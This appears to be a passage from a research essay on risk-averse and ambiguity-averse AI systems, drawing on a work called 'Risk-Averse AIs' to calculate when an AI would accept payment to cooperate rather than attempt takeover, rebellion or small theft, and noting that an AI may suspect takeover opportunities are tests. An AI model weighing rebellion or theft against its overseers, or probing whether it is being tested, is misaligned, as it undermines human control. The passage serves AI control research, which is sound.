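Ambiguity aversion can lower the payment an AI would require to cooperate, or rule out cooperation at any price. Suppose the AI has the same utility function but judges each option by its worst-case probability. If it thinks the chance of payment is between 51% and 90% and the chance of a successful rebellion is between 10% and 50%, it compares 51% with 10% and will cooperate for about $22. If the ranges are instead 30% to 90% for payment and 40% to 60% for rebellion, it compares 30% with 40%, and no payment is enough. A Bayesian who used the midpoints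 of these last two ranges, 60% and 50%, would cooperate for $179.

It would therefore be safer if an ambiguity-averse AI knew that people keep their promises than if it knew its chances in a rebellion. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that companies build a long record of paying what they promise, and notes that an AI may suspect that any apparent chance to take over is a test. Both would also help with an ambiguity-averse AI.

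A cautious AI might also want to take over to escape an unpredictable future. *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that wants paperclips and can't predict how people's choices will affect the number of paperclips in the long run. A successful takeover gives the AI 1,000 extra paperclips and frees it from this uncertainty. Yet the uncertainty raises the payment needed for cooperation only from 392.95 paperclips to 393.18, however unpredictable the future is. The increase is small partly because a failed takeover leaves the AI just as exposed to the uncertainty as cooperation does. The AI is also more likely to be paid if it cooperates than to win if it attempts a takeover, and the payment makes an uncertain future better. The same calculation works for a maxmin AI that fears the same worst-case future after cooperating as after a failed takeover.

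Too much caution can lead an AI to steal small amounts. Suppose an AI can either cooperate, with a 51% chance of getting $394, or try to steal $10, with a 99% chance of success. An AI with the utility function above cooperates, but one that is ten times as risk-averse steals. An ambiguity-averse AI could make the same choice if it knew its chances of getting away with the theft but didn't know how far to trust people's promises. As with other forms of control, the danger may come more from small, familiar acts than from a takeover.

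Risk aversion may also be more stable than ambiguity aversion. An AI with the proposed utility function satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility, so the usual series of bets that exploit inconsistent preferences wouldn't work on it. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that such an AI would have little reason to change its attitude to risk. An ambiguity-averse AI may abandon its own plans or pay to avoid information, so it could have a reason to change its attitude to ambiguity.

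Training an AI to be cautious when it knows the odds might not make it cautious when it doesn't. As *Risk-Averse AIs* puts it, an AI could be risk-averse at a roulette table but not when considering rebellion. The proposed solution is to pay the AI during its ordinary training, with payments set so that policies with higher expected reward also have higher expected utility. The trainers then don't need to know what probabilities the AI assigns. But this method rewards an AI for doing well under the actual odds in its training environment, so it wouldn't teach the AI to prefer known odds to unknown ones.
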